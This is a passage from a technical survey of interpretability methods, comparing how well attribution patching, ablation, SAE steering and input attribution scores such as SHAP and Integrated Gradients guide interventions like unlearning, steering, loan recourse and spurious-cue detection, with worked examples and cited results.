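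In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in known places, to test whether finding a fact helps to remove it. Given one place that stored a fact and one that didn't, their localisation score would rank them correctly about 98% of the time. But the place that stored the fact was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Editing through an adapter of added weights worked better for 35 of the 36.

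The ranking here matched a known answer, but following it worked about as well as tossing a coin. As in Hase and colleagues' experiment, making the same choice for every fact would have worked much better. The adapter may have worked better because it can change the model more flexibly, not because of its location, but either way an engineer relying on the localisation score would have chosen badly.

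Qian and colleagues instead score each group of parameters $g$ by what the planned update would do there:

$$\text{score}(g) = \frac{F_g - \max(R_g, P_g, 0)}{|N_g| + \epsilon}.$$

$F_g$ is the predicted amount of forgetting if the update changes only that group. $R_g$ and $P_g$ are the predicted damage to two kinds of behaviour that the model should keep, $N_g$ is the predicted change on neutral text, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each prediction is a first-order estimate, computed as a dot product between the update and a gradient. For example, if two groups both have an $N_g$ of 1, one with a forgetting effect of 10 and damage of 8 scores about 2, while one with a forgetting effect of 6 and damage of 1 scores about 5.

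The best parameters to edit depended heavily on the update. For two closely related unlearning objectives, the score selected equal-sized sets that shared only about a quarter of their parameters. A method that finds where the model stores a fact, without considering the update, would select the same set for both.

The score, combined with a step that can revise the selection during training, did better than existing methods in 19 of 20 comparisons on one dataset, though several margins were close to zero. Several older methods that kept their selection fixed did better with a third objective on another benchmark. Qian and colleagues added the revision step because a first-order estimate made before training can become outdated as the weights change. In the main test with that third objective, revising the selection helped in six cases and made no difference in the other six.

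The difficulty of unlearning depends partly on how the model represents knowledge, whichever parameters are edited. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied the same three unlearning algorithms, with the same data, to different models. With all three, models whose representations were less entangled lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep for a given amount of forgetting. If a model uses much the same structure for the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept, there may be no layer where an engineer can remove one without damaging the other.

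## Ablating and steering components inside a model

An engineer can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights, by steering or by ablating components. Ablating a component means replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text. Testing either kind of change takes a single run, so in principle nobody has to rely on a score. But a large model can have tens of thousands of neurons in each layer, and testing each one on each prompt takes a separate run, so researchers often estimate the effects and test only the most promising components.

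### Estimating patching effects from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching for every component at once. Suppose a component has the activation $a$ on one prompt and $a+\delta$ on a contrasting prompt, and $M$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. The true effect of patching and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

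One backward pass gives the gradient for all components, and estimating the effect of each patch then takes one dot product. Like influence functions, this method uses a linear approximation, although each patch is a finite change.

The tangent can be badly wrong for attention. An attention head scores the words it could read from, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two words and the first scores 6 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers its score by 8 points cuts the weight to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The tangent predicts a drop of only 0.02, because the softmax curve is almost flat at the original score. *AtP* (2024) reports many important components that attribution patching missed, especially among queries and keys, the vectors a head compares to compute its scores. The paper's corrected method, AtP\*,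 recalculates the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the tangent only for the rest of the model. In this example, it would give the drop of 0.88 exactly.

Much of the remaining error comes from later layers. Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the largest missing term is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}\mathbf{H}\delta$, where $\mathbf{H}$ is the curvature of the output as a function of the patched activation. Across three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so correcting for the activation function's curvature helps little.

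The Integrated Gradients variant replaces the single gradient with an average over several points between the two activations. With enough points, this approaches the true effect. Zhang and Wang tested it on indirect object identification (IOI), where a model must complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. For the five heads that mattered most in GPT-2, using ten points reduced the average error from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the error fell only from 52% to 41%.

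The variant also takes ten gradients per head, whereas patching the head takes one forward run, so the estimate can require more computation than the measurement it replaces. Moving all the components along the path together reduces the computation because they share gradients, but it no longer isolates each component's effect.

A few exact measurements may be a better use of the same computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. They patched a small sample of neurons in Gemma-2-9B and shifted all the other estimates by the median error in the sample. This left 17% to 26% less error than spending the same computation on patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. They warn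 that knowing the effect of each component accurately does not guarantee an accurate prediction of what happens when several are changed together.

### How well the estimates rank components

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated and measured effects of connections between components. It reports an $R^2$ of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52) and estimates that were typically about twice the true effect.

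Here too, estimates can rank components well but get the sizes of their effects wrong. Zhang and Wang measured ranking with Kendall's coefficient, which is based on how many pairs of components are in the right order. It ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, where 86% of pairs were in the right order. On that Gemma task, the estimates for the top five heads were off by half the range of true effects. A single bad estimate can also hide an important component. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true value.

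A low correlation can also hide a ranking that is useful for choosing which heads to test. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, scored all 1,024 attention heads of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on IOI, using a method that traces the answer backwards through the network. The rank correlation with exact patching was only 0.39, but about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order under exact patching was mostly noise. Among the remaining heads, the correlation was 0.905, and the two methods agreed on 14 of the top 20.

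Some of the best agreement for learned features comes from attribution graphs built with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed for a given input. The remaining computation is linear for that input, so they can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to later ones. The graph is exact for this substitute model but may not describe the original.

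*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) tested how well graphs of influence between features predict the effects of removing features from FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that processes the prompt and the picture in separate streams. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers removed each of the 30 most influential features from the original model in turn and measured how the other 29 changed. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.68 for graphs that explained image features and 0.55 for those that explained text features. The paper compares these with the 0.72 that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reported for a language model using a similar test. These correlations are fairly high, but the predictions have no units, and two pairs of features with similar predictions could differ tenfold in their measured effect. The graphs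 came from the researchers' case studies, so they are not a random sample.

The results were much worse for reward models, which score answers and provide the training signal when developers train a language model on human preferences. A reward model adds up its components' outputs and projects the sum onto one direction to get the reward. Projecting each component's output onto that direction therefore gives contributions that add up exactly to the reward, apart from a constant. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the sizes of these contributions with the effects of patching for 64 attention and MLP layers in two reward models. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.45 to +0.13.

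In one example about helpfulness, the last MLP contributed the most to the reward (5.6 points), but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30 points. The average gap between good and bad answers in that category was only 6.4 points, so this patch probably disrupted the whole computation instead of just transferring the preference.

This ranking was wrong for the intervention. A direct contribution leaves out a component's effects through later layers, so early components look unimportant. Transcoder graphs include those indirect paths, which probably explains part of the difference in results. Each of Nadaf's correlations is also based on a single pair of answers, so the values could easily change with more data.

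### Self-repair

Even exact measurements can mislead an engineer, because other components may change what they do after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. In one example, after they ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, and some later MLPs lowered the answer's score less than before. As a result, a layer's direct contribution was a poor guide to the effect of ablating it, except in the late layers.

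Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is ablated on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

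Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. Before producing its output, a language model divides its final activations by a number proportional to their overall size. Ablating a head often makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by less and amplifies everything that is left. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$, the score of the correct word changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

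Suppose the original score is 15, the ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling is enough for the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and have less to cancel once the head is ablated.

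Because of self-repair, even a perfect ranking of components by their individual ablation effects can lead to removing the wrong ones together. Suppose a main component adds 3 points to an answer's score, and a backup adds 2.7 points only when the main one is missing. A third component adds 0.5. Ablating each component alone lowers the score by 0.5 for the third, 0.3 for the main one and 0 for the backup. Removing the top two lowers the score by 0.8 points, while removing the main component and its backup lowers it by 3.

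In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe three heads in GPT-2 small that help to write the correct name in IOI sentences. Ablating all three lowered the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. Ablating the three together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

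Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless component to any score that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their alternative measures each candidate twice:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the main heads, then ablate the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
3. Rank candidates by how much the second change exceeds the first.

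This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for AtP\*, the best of the methods that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found these backups, so its success depended on which heads were removed. The method requires choosing the main heads first. An engineer could do that with an ordinary ranking, then remeasure the remaining components before deciding what else to remove, much as adaptive selection does for training data.

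Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that compensating components are dormant. They studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in those neurons step by step and measured how much later units supported the verdict. Within the normal range of activations, they describe a unit's contribution with a straight line:

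$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the true-or-false signal is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose a unit has an own contribution of 1 and a slope $\gamma$ of −3. It contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 when the signal is gone and +4 when it is reversed. Someone comparing only the intact and ablated models might conclude that the unit had started compensating for the lost signal, although its contribution followed the same rule in all three cases.

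Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The test covered one task and only units associated with words for truth or falsity. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule.

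If this account holds more widely, engineers may be able to predict some of the compensation from a few partial ablations. It also means replacing a component's output with zeros, averages or outputs from other texts removes different amounts of the signal, so a ranking measured with one kind of ablation may not hold for another.

### Removing a behaviour and producing it

Patching tests for necessity and for sufficiency can also rank the same components differently. Suppose components A and B together add 6 points to an answer's score, but only when both work, and C adds 4 points by itself. Disabling A or B in the intact model loses 6 points, while disabling C loses 4, so the necessity test ranks A and B above C. If all three are disabled and then restored one at a time, C adds 4 points while A and B each add none, so the sufficiency test ranks C first.

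| Component | Effect of breaking it in the normal run (necessity) | Effect of restoring it in the corrupted run (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 0 |
| B | −6 | 0 |
| C | −4 | +4 |

A or B is the better starting point for weakening the behaviour, but producing it by changing a single component requires C. Nadaf's patching experiment tested only whether components were necessary, so it does not show which ones could raise the reward by themselves.

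Jantsch and colleagues ran two tests on groups of components in Llama-3.1-8B. They deleted the highest-ranked heads and neurons in one test, and kept only those and deleted everything else in the other. The table summarises the model's confidence in the correct answer on factual prompts across a range of cut-offs. A good ranking has a low number in the first column, where the top components are deleted, and a high number in the second, where only they are kept.

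| Ranking method | Top components deleted | Only top components kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| Plain gradient | 0.3 | 27.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 0.0 | 123.5 |

The plain gradient looks almost perfect when judged by deletion alone, but the components it ranks highest support the answer no better than random ones. Deletion is an easy test because breaking any essential part of a model can destroy the answer. The highest figure probably exceeds 100 because the method left out components that worked against the correct answer.

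### Steering sparse autoencoder features

Someone steering with a sparse autoencoder has to choose a feature and decide whether to increase or decrease it. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores help with these choices. They used GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. The experiment went as follows:

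1. Train a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the features.
2. Score the features with SHAP, which here explains the probe's verdict, and average the scores over 2,000 reviews.
3. Steer with each of 116 features that the probe used and that were active reasonably often.
4. Measure how far each one moves GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
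5. Compute the rank correlation between scores and effects, once for their sizes and once with their signs.

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features had large effects but none of which way they would push. Probe weights did the reverse. The formula for SHAP on a linear probe suggests why. A feature's average score is

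$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation in the reviews being explained, and $\mu_j$ is its average in a background sample of 100 other reviews. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and happens to average 0.9 in the first group and 1.0 in the second. Its score is −0.2, even though increasing the feature always makes the probe's verdict more positive. The sign therefore depends partly on chance differences between two samples of similar text. The size of the score does reflect how active a feature tends to be. Since the researchers also steered more strongly with features that are normally more active, this may be why it tracked the size of the effect better than the weight did.

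A correlation of 0.256 is weak, so this is not an example of a correct ranking leading to a failed intervention. The scores explained the probe's predictions, while the steering effects were measured in GPT-2. A feature can help predict sentiment without affecting GPT-2's next word. When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient score agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but not with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

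Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed sentences in known ways and checked whether SHAP could identify the features whose activity had changed. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that SHAP ranks a changed feature above an unchanged one (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.792 when they added a clause expressing sentiment but 0.520 when they deleted a sentiment word, even though 77% of the deletions moved GPT-2's preference in the expected direction. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The comparison may also favour additions, because the researchers put the new clause at the end of the sentence and measured the features at the last word. These results come from one layer of a small model and one task.

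### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Researchers often choose to steer a feature because it is active when a concept appears. But such a feature can do little to produce the concept, and other features can help produce it while staying inactive on the words that name it. The "toxic persona" feature described earlier had the largest effect on misalignment but ranked only tenth by how much its activity rose. Ahmad and colleagues found that some neurons that write words for "true" or "false" to the output had no effect on the verdict, or even worked against it.

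Mazur and colleagues compared the effects of suppressing two sets of features in their image generator. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", they chose five features active on the words "baseball bat" and five that their attribution graph linked to the bat but that were active on related words, such as "batter" and "glove". They suppressed each set on 16 prompts with three random seeds. Suppressing the first set replaced or removed the object in 46% of images. Suppressing the second did so in only 6%, but in 88% it left an object with the right general shape that was no longer recognisable, such as a plain wooden stick in place of the bat. Choosing features by their activity on the concept's words would have found only the first set.

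Changing one concept into another can also require changing several features at once. On prompts that asked for a dog, suppressing the dog features usually removed the dog but produced a cat in only one of 36 images. Reversing a feature that normally suppresses cat features never produced a cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of images, although the combined test used different strengths. Both changes would have looked nearly useless if ranked by how often each produced a cat alone.

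The researchers also tried to stop the generator from defaulting to red when a prompt asked for, say, a white stop sign. They always suppressed the feature for red and compared ways of choosing three more to suppress. The table shows the percentage of 240 images with each outcome.

| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features suppressed | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
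| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The features found by comparing activity with a neutral prompt were the best at removing red, but suppressing them destroyed the object in three-quarters of the images. Features chosen using the graph destroyed fewer objects than features that were often active together with red, but their advantage in producing the requested colour was too small to be reliable. For a blue strawberry, suppressing the graph's features that link strawberries to red destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images.

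## Using input attributions to decide what to change

An applicant turned down by a lending model may use input attributions for recourse, to choose what to change. An engineer auditing a model may use them to look for spurious cues, which are parts of the input that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks on X-rays, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals.

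### A correct ranking that gives bad advice

Suppose a lender's model rates applicants using two features:

$$f(a,b) = 2a - 0.75a^2 + 0.5b.$$

An applicant with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ gets an output of 1.5. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$. Resetting either feature to zero lowers the output by exactly that feature's score, so the scores have the right order, signs and sizes for deletion.

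An applicant who wants a higher output would naturally try to increase $a$, which has the largest positive score.

| Change | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Reset $a$ to 0 | −1.00 |
| Reset $b$ to 0 | −0.50 |
| Raise $a$ to 2.5 | −0.69 |
| Lower $a$ to 1.5 | +0.31 |
| Raise $b$ to 1.5 | +0.25 |

Increasing $a$ from 2 lowers the output, because the output rises with $a$ only up to 4/3 and then falls. The score doesn't reflect this because it only compares the output at $a = 2$ with that at $a = 0$. The ranking is correct for deleting inputs, but the applicant wants to make a different change.

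### Why the scores don't reveal local behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the property described earlier, written here for a baseline $\mu$ that can be one input or a whole dataset:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, linearity means that a feature's score depends only on its own function. The two properties together then allow only one score for each feature, $\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, which doesn't include the slope of $f_j$ near $x_j$.

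*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that dropping the baseline doesn't solve this problem. A model that always outputs 5 depends on none of its features, so they should all score zero, but without a baseline their scores would have to add up to 5.

Here are three models with one feature each, evaluated at $x = 2$ with a baseline of zero.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope near 2 | Score |
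|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | +1 | −2 |

Models A and B have the same score, but raising the feature helps in one and hurts in the other. Models A and C behave identically near 2, yet their scores have opposite signs.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe reading a score as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores and must choose between two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" (the null hypothesis) and "raising it lowers the output" (the alternative). Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any decision rule that uses only the scores from a complete and linear method,

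$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit. The proof relies on pairs like A and B. If a rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability $p$ when it sees a score of 1, model A limits its specificity to $1-p$ and model B limits its sensitivity to $p$. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such a pair for any two local behaviours. They fix the model's behaviour near the input and change it elsewhere until the score reaches the value they want. The resulting models consist of a few linear pieces, so ordinary neural networks can reproduce them.

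This is a worst-case result over a rich class of models, and it doesn't show how often trained models behave like A and B. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, since the scores then give the right direction. But the problem also occurs in simple models. For the family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the score gives the wrong sign for the slope at $x = 1$ at least a quarter of the time.

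Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone, and three were image collections. The test had four steps:

1. Train ten networks per dataset and pick 20 test examples.
2. Vary one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, and record the outputs.
3. For recourse, check whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it. For spurious cues, check whether the output varies unusually strongly.
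4. See how well the attribution scores predict these answers, using 40 different cut-offs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered copies). On images, every method was close to chance.

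The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, whereas an engineer who suspects a watermark would change the whole watermark. The researchers also didn't check whether the scores correctly ranked features by the effect of resetting them to the baseline. The experiments therefore show that the scores were poor guides to small changes, but not that a correct ranking failed.

### When a gradient is enough

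A gradient correctly describes an infinitesimal change. In the lending example, the slope with respect to $a$ is −1, so it tells the applicant to lower $a$. How far the applicant can follow this advice depends on the curvature. If the second derivative is never larger than $M$ in size, then for a change of $t$,

$$\big|f(x+t) - f(x) - f'(x)\,t\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}Mt^2.$$

The gradient therefore gives the right direction for any change smaller than $2|f'(x)|/M$. Here $M$ is 1.5, which gives a limit of 1.33. Lowering $a$ by less than 1.33 raises the output, and lowering it by more than that reduces the output.

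Without a limit on curvature, the gradient can be useless in practice. The function $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ rises steadily over any noticeable distance, but its slope varies between −9 and 11.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that could have produced it to a less complex set, where complexity is the set's ability to fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are small. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish limits on how sharply a model's output can change, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout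 a region around the input.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can ever change the output by $\epsilon$ or more, and the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. If the output does reach $\epsilon$ somewhere, it can't drop back to zero immediately, so a random query has a reasonable chance of landing where the effect is visible. With $n$ random queries, their test has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

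$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. If ten pixels can all change at once, a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the queries needed grow exponentially with the number of features. Someone who suspects a particular watermark needs far fewer, since they can erase it and run the model again.

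### Recourse near a decision boundary

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that would achieve the person's goal whenever such a change is within reach. It is robust if it is continuous, so that similar applicants get similar advice, as people might reasonably expect.

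Suppose a model accepts everybody whose feature $x$ is at most −1 or at least 1, and people can change $x$ by up to 1.2. Somebody at −0.5 can succeed only by moving down, and somebody at 0.5 only by moving up, so an attribution whose sign shows which way to move must be negative for the first and positive for the second. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them, and the person at that point gets no advice even though moving in either direction would work. The only way to avoid this is for the attribution to jump from negative to positive, which gives two almost identical people opposite advice.

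Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem using a website that accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The check squares the difference, so its slope is zero when the two are equally bright. For one rejected portrait, darkening the background would have made it acceptable, but the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero.

The theorem applies to every continuous attribution method, even one with perfect knowledge of the model. Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity first, since the purpose is recourse. A counterfactual explanation, which finds the nearest input with the desired result, provides recourse whenever that input is within reach. In simple cases, its advice changes abruptly only where two such inputs are equally near. Another option is to list every direction of change that provides recourse.

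The conflict also disappears if the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two accepted inputs never leaves the region. The nearest accepted input is then always unique. Linear classifiers have convex accepted regions, but adding a single squared feature can make the region non-convex.

### Advice for rejected loan applicants

Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and many report the features with the highest attribution scores. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether acting on such reasons would help. They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the four highest-scoring features for each rejected applicant. They then tried every feasible change to each feature separately, which ruled out changes such as becoming younger.

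On one dataset, a logistic regression model rejected 56% of applicants. Of these, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change several, and 22.2% could not reverse it. A list of single features could therefore have helped at most 41.0%. For 22.7% of rejected applicants, SHAP's list included a feature that would work, which is 55% of those a list could have helped. LIME's list did so for 7.3%, or 18% of those it could have helped.

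Leaving out features that nobody can change raised SHAP's figure to 29.7%. On a second dataset, where 74.2% could have succeeded with one change, the same step raised SHAP's figure from zero to 34.9%. Cheon and colleagues didn't check whether the scores correctly reflected the effect of deleting features, so the rankings behind these failures may or may not have been correct.

One proposal is to replace attribution scores with a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to a feature that lead to approval. Suppose an applicant has three loans and no guarantor, and the model would approve them with two loans or none but not with one. The number of loans then scores 2/3. If adding a guarantor always leads to approval, having a guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't choose to change it.

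A list based on this score contains only features that can change the decision on their own, but people still need to know how far to change them and in which direction. In one of the models, an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approval by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581.

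### Detecting spurious cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal spurious cues. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and made them rely on a planted cue by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then confirmed the reliance by intervention, adding the cue to other images. They counted a model as reliant if this switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

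All four feature attribution methods highlighted a visible tag in models that relied on it, but they also highlighted it in normal models. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the Integrated Gradients map and a map marking only the tag (where 1 means identical) was 0.67 for the reliant model and 0.46 for the normal one. On dog photographs, the figures were 0.79 and 0.77. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

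The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a reliant model was 4. With SmoothGrad it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about spurious cues, so the maps raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which tests a concept the user names, and only among people who had received the warning.

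Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to this way of measuring similarity. In an artificial test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965, almost as high as the ideal maps' score of 1. They instead trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model relied on a cue. For pictures of simple shapes with a planted stripe, the classifier was right 83% of the time using attribution maps. It was right 90% of the time even on images of the affected class that didn't contain the stripe.

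The maps therefore contained information that people tend to miss. But the classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue and 70 that didn't, and an engineer looking for an unknown cue has no such examples.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found another reason for false alarms, which is that a feature can receive high importance because it is present in the image, even if it was not a useful cue in training. They trained three groups of classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer correlated with either animal. Yet in all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance. Between the first two groups, whether the watermark had been a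 useful cue explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in its importance. Whether it was present in the test image explained 61% to 70%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how bright or sharp-edged part of an image is. But some of the importance may be genuine, because even models trained without the watermark did slightly worse on images that contained it. A map can correctly show that a watermark affects the output even if the model never learned to use it as a cue.

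Low scores can mislead an engineer too. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP score is zero at every point in the data. SHAP combines feature values from different examples into inputs that never occur in the data, and the function's values at those inputs can hide the dependence. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, and prove that if a feature's average score is still small, removing the feature has little effect.

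Correlated features make the importance ranking itself unreliable. In a simulation in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), two correlated features had equal effects, and SHAP's ranking of them flipped about half the time.

Some newer methods have done better with planted cues. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much a classifier relies on images and on text, and flags inputs where the balance is unusual. At one setting, it detected 81% of planted text cues, with false-positive rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets. *Hide and Seek* (2026) strengthened a planted cue in four steps and measured how much importance its method gave to genuine concepts. This importance fell as the models' accuracy on clean images fell (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets).

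### Removing the suspected cue

An engineer with a particular cue in mind can test it by taking it out. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, the word "never" often goes with contradictions, but that doesn't show that a trained classifier uses it. Their procedure has five steps:

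1. Have a language model propose possible cues, each written as a line of code that detects it.
2. Keep the cues that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the cue is present but the label is wrong.
4. Have a language model rewrite examples to remove the cue while preserving the meaning, and check that it has done both.
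5. Measure how much the predicted probability of the label falls.

The test confirmed nine of ten cues for the language model BERT but only six for the related model RoBERTa, even though both were trained on the same data. Correcting the classifiers for the confirmed cues raised their accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test set designed to defeat such shortcuts. For classifiers that labeled reviews as positive or negative, the procedure found suspicious cues in the data but none that the models relied on, and correcting for those cues didn't help.

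The rewriting step is the weak point because a rewrite can change more than the intended cue. When an example contained several cues, they were removed together by default, so the effect measured for one cue may include the effects of others.

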